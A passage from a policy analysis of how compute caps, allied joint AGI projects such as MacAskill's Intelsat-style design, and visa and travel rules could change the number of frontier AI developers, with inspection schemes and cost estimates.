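The last row shows that an exemption does not always create a monopoly. An exempt project becomes the only frontier developer if it uses more than k times the cap, which is 4.5 units here. With 4 units, it would still have three rivals.

Unlike a ceiling, a limit on growth preserves the ratios between developers. If all six double their compute in a year, they will have 16, 10, 8, 4, 2 and 1.2 units, and three will still qualify. Larsen and Dean's limit also preserves ratios, since 15% of 8 units is twice 15% of 4.

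Exempting smaller developers from a 15% limit would help them catch up. If the 2-unit developer kept spending 64% of its compute on research and training, it would use 1.28 units, while the 8-unit developer could use only 1.2. An exemption can therefore raise or lower the number of frontier developers, depending on whether it goes to followers or to the leader.

### Who might get an exemption

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow larger training runs for purposes such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars. The head of the treaty's technical body could also exempt other activities that seemed safe. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so neither could easily get one for its own general-purpose project.

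A jointly run project would have a better chance. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once they had a cautious, globally monitored AI project and other safeguards. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which proposes putting all frontier development under one international organisation, but he thinks this would need even more political will than national caps. If countries kept the cap on everyone else, either arrangement would leave one frontier developer in the world. A project run by a group of allies could have the same effect within their bloc.

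National caps would be more likely to exempt a national project. Governments often exclude their own security work from technology laws, and Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act exempts military AI. If an American cap had a similar exemption, the Pentagon could pay a company to train a model that no company could legally train for itself. If it gave contracts to several developers, as it did in 2025, several could stay at the frontier. If it chose only one developer, the cap would reduce the number of frontier developers much as a merger would, without the legal trouble of combining companies.

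### Whether a cap would make developers equal

The example of the six developers counts only compute, but developers also differ in their methods, data and staff. Suppose the 8-unit developer's methods are three times as efficient as its rivals'. Under a cap of 1.5, its model would match one that a rival trained with 4.5 units, so the bar would be 1.5 and only four developers would qualify. If its methods were four times as efficient, it would be the only frontier developer, even though three others could train with just as much compute.

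Training methods can differ greatly in how much compute they need. DeepSeek's V3 took far less compute to train than Meta's Llama, though DeepSeek did not keep its methods secret. A cap would make secret methods more valuable, because developers with weaker methods could no longer compensate with larger training runs.

Leaders could also use their spare chips to train several models and release the best one. A developer with 8 units could make five full training runs of 1.5 units each, while one with 1 unit could make only one smaller run. Aguirre's accounting rules would allow this, because the compute used for rejected trial models does not count towards the limit on the model that is kept. In distillation, however, the compute used to train the stronger model does count towards the total for the model that learns from it.

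Governments disagree about how to count compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a dispute over whether limits should cover only a model's initial training or also later training and use. If a cap covered only initial training, a leading developer could use its spare compute to improve the model afterwards or to let it work longer on each question.

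States could reduce the leaders' advantage by making them share their methods. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, so dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The publication rule may matter as much as the delay, because followers would otherwise have to rediscover what the leaders knew.

### Falling costs and fixed limits

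A fixed cap gets cheaper to reach every year. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $560 million. Aguirre cites a study finding that the cost of the same computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, the run would cost about $190 million after three years. Many more companies could afford it, although they would still need good researchers and data.

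Better training methods also let developers build more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in five years could match one that needs 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about half of what Grok 4 used. To keep preventing dangerous models, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

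Scher and colleagues would let the technical body of their proposed treaty lower the compute limits, and they would ban research that advances general AI or helps people evade monitoring. Larger permitted training runs could use only approved methods.

Their limit is so low that it would stop frontier development while it was in force. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $560,000 at the same rent, so hundreds of organisations could afford one. But their models would be far weaker than existing ones, which developers could still run but could barely improve. Under the k rule, all these organisations would count equally, although none of them would be training a model near the highest capability available.

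### A cap in only one bloc

If the United States capped its developers at 1.5 units of training compute and a Chinese developer reached 5, the threshold for a frontier developer would be 1.7 units and no American company would qualify. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese halt would probably last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

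If the United States capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP, American developers would lose their lead more slowly than under a halt, because they could keep improving their methods. Alibaba used about one sixty-seventh of that amount to train Qwen3-Max. If the compute used in the largest Chinese runs grew fivefold a year, it would reach the American limit in about spring 2028, though Chinese developers might match American models sooner by using compute more efficiently.

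*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reply to the claim that China would keep advancing at its present speed. But Chinese developers also make their own discoveries, so an American cap would probably slow them without stopping them. Lifland and colleagues therefore want domestic limits to lead to international ones. Aguirre would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to follow.

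### How inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues propose that each country list its AI chip clusters within 120 days, with their locations and chip serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would need to give 14 days' notice and get permission before moving them. Inspectors would examine the code and data before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. They could also use cameras, measure a data center's electricity use, and rerun some of its declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly.

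Hidden chips are the main problem for any such register, and they matter much more under a low cap. The table below combines the treaty proposal's views on finding data centers with how long each one would take to exceed a cap. The times use the proposal's assumption that H100s run at half their top speed in low-precision training.

| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to exceed 10^24 FLOP | Time to exceed 10^27 FLOP |
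|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite hard | 4 months | More than 300 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |

A country could therefore break the lower limit with a data center that foreign intelligence might miss, but would need a very large one to break the higher limit in a reasonable time. The higher limit is easier to enforce, but it allows much more capable models.

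Aguirre would rely more on the chips themselves. A regulator could authorize each chip to do a certain amount of computing and renew the authorization only if the owner followed the rules. It could also check a chip's location by timing its response to a signal, or limit which other chips it could connect to. Developers would report training runs above 10^25 FLOP, at first with quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof.

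Aguirre thinks existing chips have enough security features for a first version of this system. But Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around current features, and think developing features that can withstand a determined government could take two to five years. Until then they would rely on inspectors in data centers. Their caution seems justified for a treaty between rivals, since each would have the skill and the motive to defeat the other's controls.

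A cap on a company's research share would need a different kind of inspection, because the auditor would have to know what the company used its chips for. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit. In the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they concede that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% limit could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the rules allowed.

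Research on better methods is even harder to monitor than training. Scher and colleagues hope to monitor it through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections, because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But AI systems can increasingly do this research, and it is much harder to detect whether a running model is helping with banned research than whether someone is training a new model. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that delay would make a treaty harder to verify.

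An effective system for enforcing compute caps would also give governments a great deal of power. Aguirre acknowledges that national control over computing would look a lot like nationalizing it, but considers this safer than merging AI companies with the government. Officials who can renew every chip's permission to operate could harm competition by quietly favoring one developer, without writing an exemption into law.

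### The politics of 2026

Slowing AI down is popular in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in November.

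People who want a slower pace do not necessarily want a compute cap. The July letter asked for tools that could slow development, not for a limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the government to try some form of pacing but describes the consensus behind it as fragile, with no agreement on how it would work. He worries that politicians will hurriedly choose a flawed method if nobody prepares a better one.

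Even compute-based rules much weaker than a cap meet resistance. In October, David Sacks objected to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for frontier models in Anthropic's draft bill, arguing that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed threshold can cover more developers over time, as he argues, but a cap set much higher would at first restrict only the leaders.

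A worldwide cap is unlikely before AI becomes transformative, unless a disaster persuades both the US and Chinese governments to support one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government has the political will for their treaty. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust, but AI developers could reach transformative capability before those steps lead to a cap.

An emergency American pause is more plausible. Lifland and colleagues think the government could order one with almost no preparation, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Unlike the Fable order, a pause on training inside the United States could not rest on export controls, so officials would need a different legal basis. During the pause, the ranking of American developers would stay roughly the same, and Chinese developers would have a chance to catch up.

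Limits on growth would take longer, because CAISI's power to set them would probably start only 18 months after the SAFE AI Act became law. They are easier to adopt than a worldwide ceiling because they need only one country's approval and let every company keep growing. Because every company could keep growing, the limits would do little to change the number of frontier developers unless CAISI set looser ones for smaller companies or for a project the government favored.

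## Joint AI projects among allied states

Allied governments could lower the number of frontier developers by replacing the existing companies with one shared project, or raise it by pooling their money to start a new developer. No government has adopted any of the American-led proposals for a shared monopoly. Seven European countries launched a joint laboratory on 2 December 2026, but its resources equal about 1% of OpenAI's spending.

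### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill designs a shared monopoly on AGI. He models it on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. MacAskill calls the design a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

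MacAskill's proposed founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. MacAskill reserves 10% for countries that follow the project's rules and offers the remaining 23% to later investors, including companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, but companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

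The two-thirds vote threshold protects the allies less than it seems to, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, barely enough to meet the threshold. But if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could meet the threshold by itself. The allies' only protection would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out.

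The treaty would create the monopoly by capping training compute and exempting the project from the cap. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. The largest training runs probably already exceed that limit, so the leading companies would need permission immediately. Countries outside the project that obeyed the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

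The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The number of frontier developers would depend on how many companies it hired. If it chose only Anthropic, the other companies' model lineages would end or fall behind. If it paid Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to train separate models, three lineages would continue, all funded by the same customer.

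### How the original Intelsat worked

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States kept control of Intelsat while giving its allies some influence. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic, and the rules kept its voting share at 50.5% or more as other countries joined. It could therefore veto any decision, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes.

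For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

An American company called COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Congress had created COMSAT in 1962 and set aside half its shares for telecommunications carriers and half for the public.

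The United States had the technology to build the system alone, and its allies put little pressure on it to share. It chose to share because President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and the goodwill of developing countries. It also needed other countries to permit ground stations on their territory, and it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would mainly serve rich countries.

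The allies accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement committed members to negotiate new terms, which capped the American share of the votes at 40% from 1973. MacAskill's treaty would similarly expire by 2045, or five years after AGI if that came sooner.

### Where the comparison fails

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will accept limits on its control of a strategic technology when it expects to benefit, but much weaker evidence that the government could close existing AI developers. In 1962 AT&T had plans and an experimental satellite but no commercial system, whereas an AGI project would have to displace companies that already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their models. The government had also developed much of the satellite technology and controlled the rockets, while private companies own nearly all AI chips.

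MacAskill and Hadshar point out that AGI would have far more military value than communications satellites, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it. They also note that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are both irreplaceable for now in making advanced chips. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but it could slow the talks by giving them more reason to hold out for better terms.

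A promise to renegotiate might also be less credible than it was in 1964, when the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink. If AGI made the American lead grow, the United States would have less reason to give up votes later, and its allies would have no obvious way to force it to.

MacAskill tries to solve this problem with technical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. These measures would protect the allies better than a promise, but MacAskill concedes the United States might not accept the shutdown switches.

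Intelsat's monopoly did not last. The Soviet Union launched a small rival in 1971, and national and regional systems followed. MacAskill's proposed ban on large training runs is meant to prevent similar rivals to a joint AI project, so the ban is more important to his design than anything he borrows from Intelsat.

### A partnership that absorbs the companies gradually

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and allied countries shared the costs. The United States would probably consult its partners and then decide by itself. An ally that disagreed could complain or leave.

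The partners would first order the next generation of AI chips and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would repeat the process every year or two with newer chips and a larger model. They would absorb the remaining private developers only later. Belfield would not ban private training runs, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a set period. Belfield expects this to reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

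The k rule gives a rough estimate of how long the partnership would need exclusive access to new chips. Suppose the partnership's training runs start at the same size as the private developers' and grow fivefold a year, while the private developers' runs stop growing. After about eight months, the partnership's runs would be three times as large, and with k = 3 the private developers would no longer count as frontier developers.

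Starting level with existing frontier developers would be the hard part, because governments buy equipment slowly. Belfield notes that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending. But the plan would be much easier to begin than MacAskill's, because no company would have to give up anything at first. Until its last stage, the plan would leave the number of developers unchanged, or raise it by one if the pilot built a new lineage.

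### The case for investor-owned companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that private companies should develop AGI under government rules, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. The host country would promise not to seize the companies. The present system is fairly close to this, so a version with several companies would not reduce the number of developers. Bostrom also describes a version in which one favored company buys up its rivals, and he does not choose between the two.

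Bostrom's model would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, because company law and property rights already exist. Private investors would pay for it. Company leaders would probably prefer it, since they could run their own research instead of doing contract work for governments. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company.

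Bostrom also points out that an international project would not stop anyone else from developing AGI, so closing its competitors would require a separate agreement. If countries ever became willing to sign one, they might be equally willing to close their own projects in favor of an investor-owned company. He accepts that they might prefer a jointly run project, partly because the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

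However, owning shares would not guarantee access to the technology. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June 2026, a foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept their shares but lost access to the model. Bostrom acknowledges that a host government might restrict sales in this way, and that rival powers might therefore continue their own projects.

MacAskill and Hadshar raise a more basic objection in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first AGI project could become powerful enough to act as a world government. Company boards were not designed for that role, and the chief executive or a few large shareholders might end up with the power. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that before a private project became that powerful, a government would take it over, in a hurry and without its allies.

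The choice between these models depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, competitors, courts and regulators can restrain a company, and Bostrom's model has fewer drawbacks. If one developer could leave everyone else behind within months, foreign shareholders would have little protection, and competing companies would find it hard to pause. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project because he now expects an explosive improvement in AI software to be less dramatic than he once thought.

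### Europe's joint laboratory

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission at a summit in Paris. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the initiative will be a non-profit laboratory that publishes its research and starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU (AI chip) time a year for the same period. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

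These sums are tiny beside an American developer's budget. OpenAI's projected loss for 2026 implies spending of about $34 billion that year, even if its revenue has not grown since the end of 2025. The private pledges to the European laboratory come to €160 million a year, and the computing time is worth another $200 million at $2 an hour. Together they equal just over 1% of OpenAI's spending. If the laboratory spent its whole first €1 billion in one year, that would be about 3%.

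The computing time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year. If they were H100s working at 40% of top speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, a little over a quarter of the computation used to train Grok 4. The largest training runs have probably grown about tenfold since Grok 4. With k = 3, the laboratory would need 11 times its yearly allowance for a single frontier training run.

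The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU hours to train V3, so the European laboratory would have enough computing power for about 35 runs of that size each year. It would still need DeepSeek's skill, and V3 is now two years old. But if the laboratory were well run, it could probably build good models, even if they were well behind the best.

However, the laboratory's founders mainly want to do long-term research that is too slow for venture capital and too expensive for universities, rather than catch up with today's language models. This research might produce a better method that lets the laboratory reach the frontier without an American company's budget, though that is unlikely. Because the laboratory plans to publish openly, American companies could quickly use the same method with far more chips. The laboratory might then change how everyone builds AI without becoming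 a frontier developer itself.

A joint project could also add developers by creating new companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, discusses a similar plan, the Frontier AI Initiative, which would hand promising ventures to private investors once the ventures were ready. Any such company would face the same costs as existing European developers, such as France's Mistral.

Europe is spending more on shared computing power than on its shared laboratory.

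| European plan | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI Initiative | More than €1 billion at first | One research laboratory |
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion, public and private | Seven large data centers with many users |
| Investment plan reported in November 2026 | €50 billion | AI and quantum computing |

The European Commission announced €20 billion for gigafactories in February 2025, and the EU invited bids for seven sites in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that start-ups, universities and public agencies would share the sites. Sharing should help many small developers, but a site would create a frontier developer only if one user could have most of it for months. The largest of the three plans, described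 in CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026), is worth less than two years of OpenAI's spending.

Belfield suggests a stronger alternative for American allies if the United States excludes them. They could combine chip suppliers in the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. That would be €14–20 billion a year, or roughly half to two-thirds of OpenAI's spending. It might well be enough to add a frontier developer. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defense, so they would be reluctant to join a project it opposed.

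The aircraft maker Airbus is the best precedent for such a project. European governments backed it to compete with American manufacturers. It began in 1970 and took until 2003 to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing.

### Why Washington might share control

An allied project would let the United States share the cost of frontier training, but the US government pays for very little of that training now. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If members paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other founders $150 billion. The US government would spend less than if it funded the whole run itself, but far more than if it left the funding to private investors. Cost-sharing is therefore likely to persuade Washington only if it has already decided to fund a national project.

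Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. Withholding them would take effect slowly, because American companies already own millions of chips and existing factories could keep running for some time. The threat would therefore matter more in a ten-year race than in a two-year one.

MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve itself explosively. They would then accept much greater sacrifices, and allies would make stronger threats to avoid being left out. But the same belief could make American leaders less willing to share, since they would be giving other countries a veto over the most powerful technology ever built. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity, which would give them little reason to set up a monopoly.

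### Why the companies might agree

The company that won the project's main contract would get larger training runs and government protection, while its rivals would have to stop training frontier models. No leading developer could be sure of winning, so all of them would probably resist unless the project gave each one a contract or paid them to stop training.

Paying frontier AI developers in shares would be difficult under MacAskill's design. OpenAI and Anthropic were together valued at about $1.2 trillion earlier in 2026. If they received the entire 23% of shares set aside for later investors, the project would have to be worth about $5.4 trillion for them to break even. Google would then get nothing, and no shares would be left for other countries to buy.

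Private investment has kept up with the rising cost of frontier training so far. Companies would be more willing to join an allied project if private investors could no longer afford that training. Belfield expects that even the largest firms would have to stake their survival on a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A government could also make companies join by controlling who gets chips, though it would not need allies to do that.

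The time needed to negotiate is another obstacle. Intelsat's members took two years to sign their first agreement, which was unusually fast. If talks on an AGI project began in early 2027 and moved as quickly, they would end in early 2029, before the project had trained a model. A shared monopoly is therefore unlikely before AI becomes transformative, unless AI progress slows or a disaster frightens governments into acting much faster.

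The United States could act sooner by merging its own developers first and inviting allies to contribute afterwards. The merger would reduce the number of developers before the allies joined, and the allies would have little to bargain with. Britain and Canada joined the Manhattan Project on similar terms. They contributed scientists and research, but after the war the United States refused to share the bomb with them.

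## Immigration rules and the movement of researchers

Governments can also use visas, travel bans and security rules to influence who works for a frontier developer. The measures of 2025 and 2026 have not visibly changed the number of developers. Limits on what foreign researchers may work on would probably matter more than visa fees, because the leading American developers depend heavily on people from abroad.

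### Why a shortage of people can limit the number

Published papers leave out much of what a team needs to know to train a large model. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. Over two months, its engineers restarted the training run by hand at least 35 times because of failed hardware or unstable training. Each time, they had to decide how far back in the run to restart and which settings to change. People learn to make these decisions mainly by working on large runs, which few organisations can pay for.

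Experienced people are therefore scarce and expensive. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The supply of experienced people limits the number of developers, much as revenue does. If a country has 1,000 of them and each developer needs 200, it can staff five developers. If 400 leave, it can staff three. These figures are invented, but 200 is a plausible team size, since DeepSeek's main papers up to early 2025 had about that many authors between them.

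New developers often begin when experienced people leave an existing one, as Anthropic's founders did. Mistral's three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta to start the company in Paris in 2023. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and did research at Google and Meta before founding Moonshot in Beijing.

Visa rules can discourage foreign workers from leaving a job to start a company. The H-1B, the main American work visa for foreign graduates, requires an employer to sponsor the holder. A holder who resigns usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave the country. This helps existing developers keep their staff and makes new ones less likely to form in the United States.

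### Where the researchers come from

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, studied researchers who had papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and grouped them by the country of their first degree. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned that degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample includes university researchers, so it is only a rough guide to the staff of frontier developers.

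Meta's recruitment suggests that the foreign share can be even higher at a developer. Mark Zuckerberg named 11 new researchers when he announced the company's superintelligence laboratory in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants and seven came from China, according to the New York Times.

Immigrants also start many American AI companies. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favors more immigration, found in 2023 that 28 of 43 leading AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, founded the frontier developer xAI and co-founded another, OpenAI, with a group that included the Russian-born Ilya Sutskever.

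Chinese developers depend much less on foreign training. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek authors. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. Closing American universities to Chinese students would therefore do little to stop a company like DeepSeek, although it might have stopped Yang from gaining the experience he took to Moonshot.

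### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. Congress caps the total number of new H-1B visas for most employers at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. The fee applies mainly to workers hired from abroad. It generally does not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the country, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

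Federal judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld it because immigration law gives the president broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners, the law firm Fragomen reported. But on 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Visa Application Fee Rejected by Judge* (2026). A judge in California also rejected the policies behind the fee because agencies had not followed proper rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

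In July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while it considers the government's appeal, as JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports. In September Trump extended the fee for another year, but Sorokin's ruling still prevents the government from collecting it. Fredrikson, another law firm, does not expect the appeals court's final decision until 2027.

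The administration has also proposed a replacement for the 2025 fee that would affect AI developers more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for foreign graduates of American universities. These graduates are an important source of AI researchers, and the 2025 fee mostly did not apply to them. Universities and non-profit research organisations would not pay the new fee.

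### Which employers can pay

A frontier developer could easily afford the proposed fee. Hiring 500 people this way in a year would cost about $52 million, or 0.13% of the $40 billion annual spending in the earlier example. For a researcher whom rivals would offer $100 million, the fee is about a thousandth of that offer.

The fee would be much harder for a small start-up to pay. Fees for three hires would cost a company with $5 million about 6% of its money. The Department of Homeland Security counts 14,541 small organisations among the 28,649 that filed petitions under the limit in the 2025 fiscal year, and estimates that one fee would exceed 1% of yearly revenue for 76% of the small ones. *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* (McKenzie, 2026) quotes Bo Cooper, a lawyer, who says the employer would get no refund if the government refused the visa, and could lose the worker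 to a competitor after paying.

But few of these companies would train a frontier model, and those that try usually have far more money. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within about three months. Fifty fees would have cost it 0.5% of that sum. Leading researchers can also often use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit and is not subject to either fee.

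The fee might even help rich developers get visas. Large outsourcing companies, which supply computer staff to other businesses, used to compete for many of the available visas. Their registrations have fallen by 92%, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). The government also now favors higher-paid workers when it chooses which petitions to accept, which gives AI developers another advantage.

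It is hard to measure how many employers the 2025 fee deterred. HRD's *Federal judge voids Trump's $100K H-1B fee* reports that the government had received only 85 payments by 15 February 2026. However, companies normally file petitions under the annual limit from April, so most had little reason to pay during the fee's first five months.

Earlier visa lotteries provide better evidence that small companies do worse when they cannot hire foreigners. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner, 2022) found that start-ups that were luckier in the H-1B lottery were more likely to attract venture capital and to go public. Because the lottery was random, the visas probably caused the difference. A permanent fee could therefore reduce the number of American companies that grow large enough to attempt frontier training, though the effect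 would take years and is likely to be small.

### Chinese limits on travel

China is trying to keep its researchers from leaving. Bloomberg reported on 28 September, citing unnamed sources, that since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some executives' spouses and children now also need permission for even short trips abroad. iNews24 notes that China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state companies.

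New rules that took effect on 15 September let the Chinese government ban people from leaving the country if it thinks they endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

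In the short run these limits probably help keep the number of Chinese developers up. American companies cannot easily hire away a researcher who needs permission to travel, and founders cannot easily follow Manus to Singapore. The limits do not stop people from moving between Chinese companies, so an engineer can still leave Tencent to start a rival in Beijing.

Restrictions on leaving China could reduce its supply of AI specialists in the long run. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them. Chinese researchers in America may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again. Such restrictions would not have trapped DeepSeek's staff, who mostly trained in China, but they might have discouraged someone with Yang's career from returning to found a company like Moonshot.

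### Foreign staff and security clearances

For 18 days, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models in their research. If the order had lasted, Anthropic would have had to divide its staff by nationality and give its most important work to American citizens.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Eighteen days was too short to test his prediction. Anthropic released the top-ranked model five months later, so it evidently kept enough of the people it needed.

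A permanent rule might also be less severe in practice. American export law already treats sharing certain controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. Chipmakers get licences for such employees, and AI developers could do the same. But the government could refuse licences for Chinese citizens, who would be among the hardest to replace.

Requiring security clearances would cause a larger and more lasting loss of researchers for a national project. Only American citizens can normally get a clearance. The government can give some foreigners limited access to secret material, but not to top-secret material. Suppose a project wanted to take on 1,000 researchers with the same backgrounds as MacroPolo's sample. About 370 would have American first degrees, and most of these would presumably be citizens. If all of them and half of the other 630 were citizens,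 roughly 685 could apply for clearances, and the project would lose almost a third of the researchers before any background checks.

Those checks would remove more people and take time. A top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, which is about the same length as the American lead over China in AI. The government could speed up clearances for a favored project, or let researchers start work while it investigated them.

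Excluding all foreigners from the Manhattan Project would have kept out a valuable researcher as well as a spy. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British scientists, gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

People rejected by a national project could also help build a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communism, and in 1955 it let him go to China, where he led its missile programme. A merger with strict clearance rules could leave the United States with one developer while giving other countries the experienced people to start more.

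### Recruitment abroad

Several governments have tried to attract researchers who cannot enter the United States or no longer want to stay.

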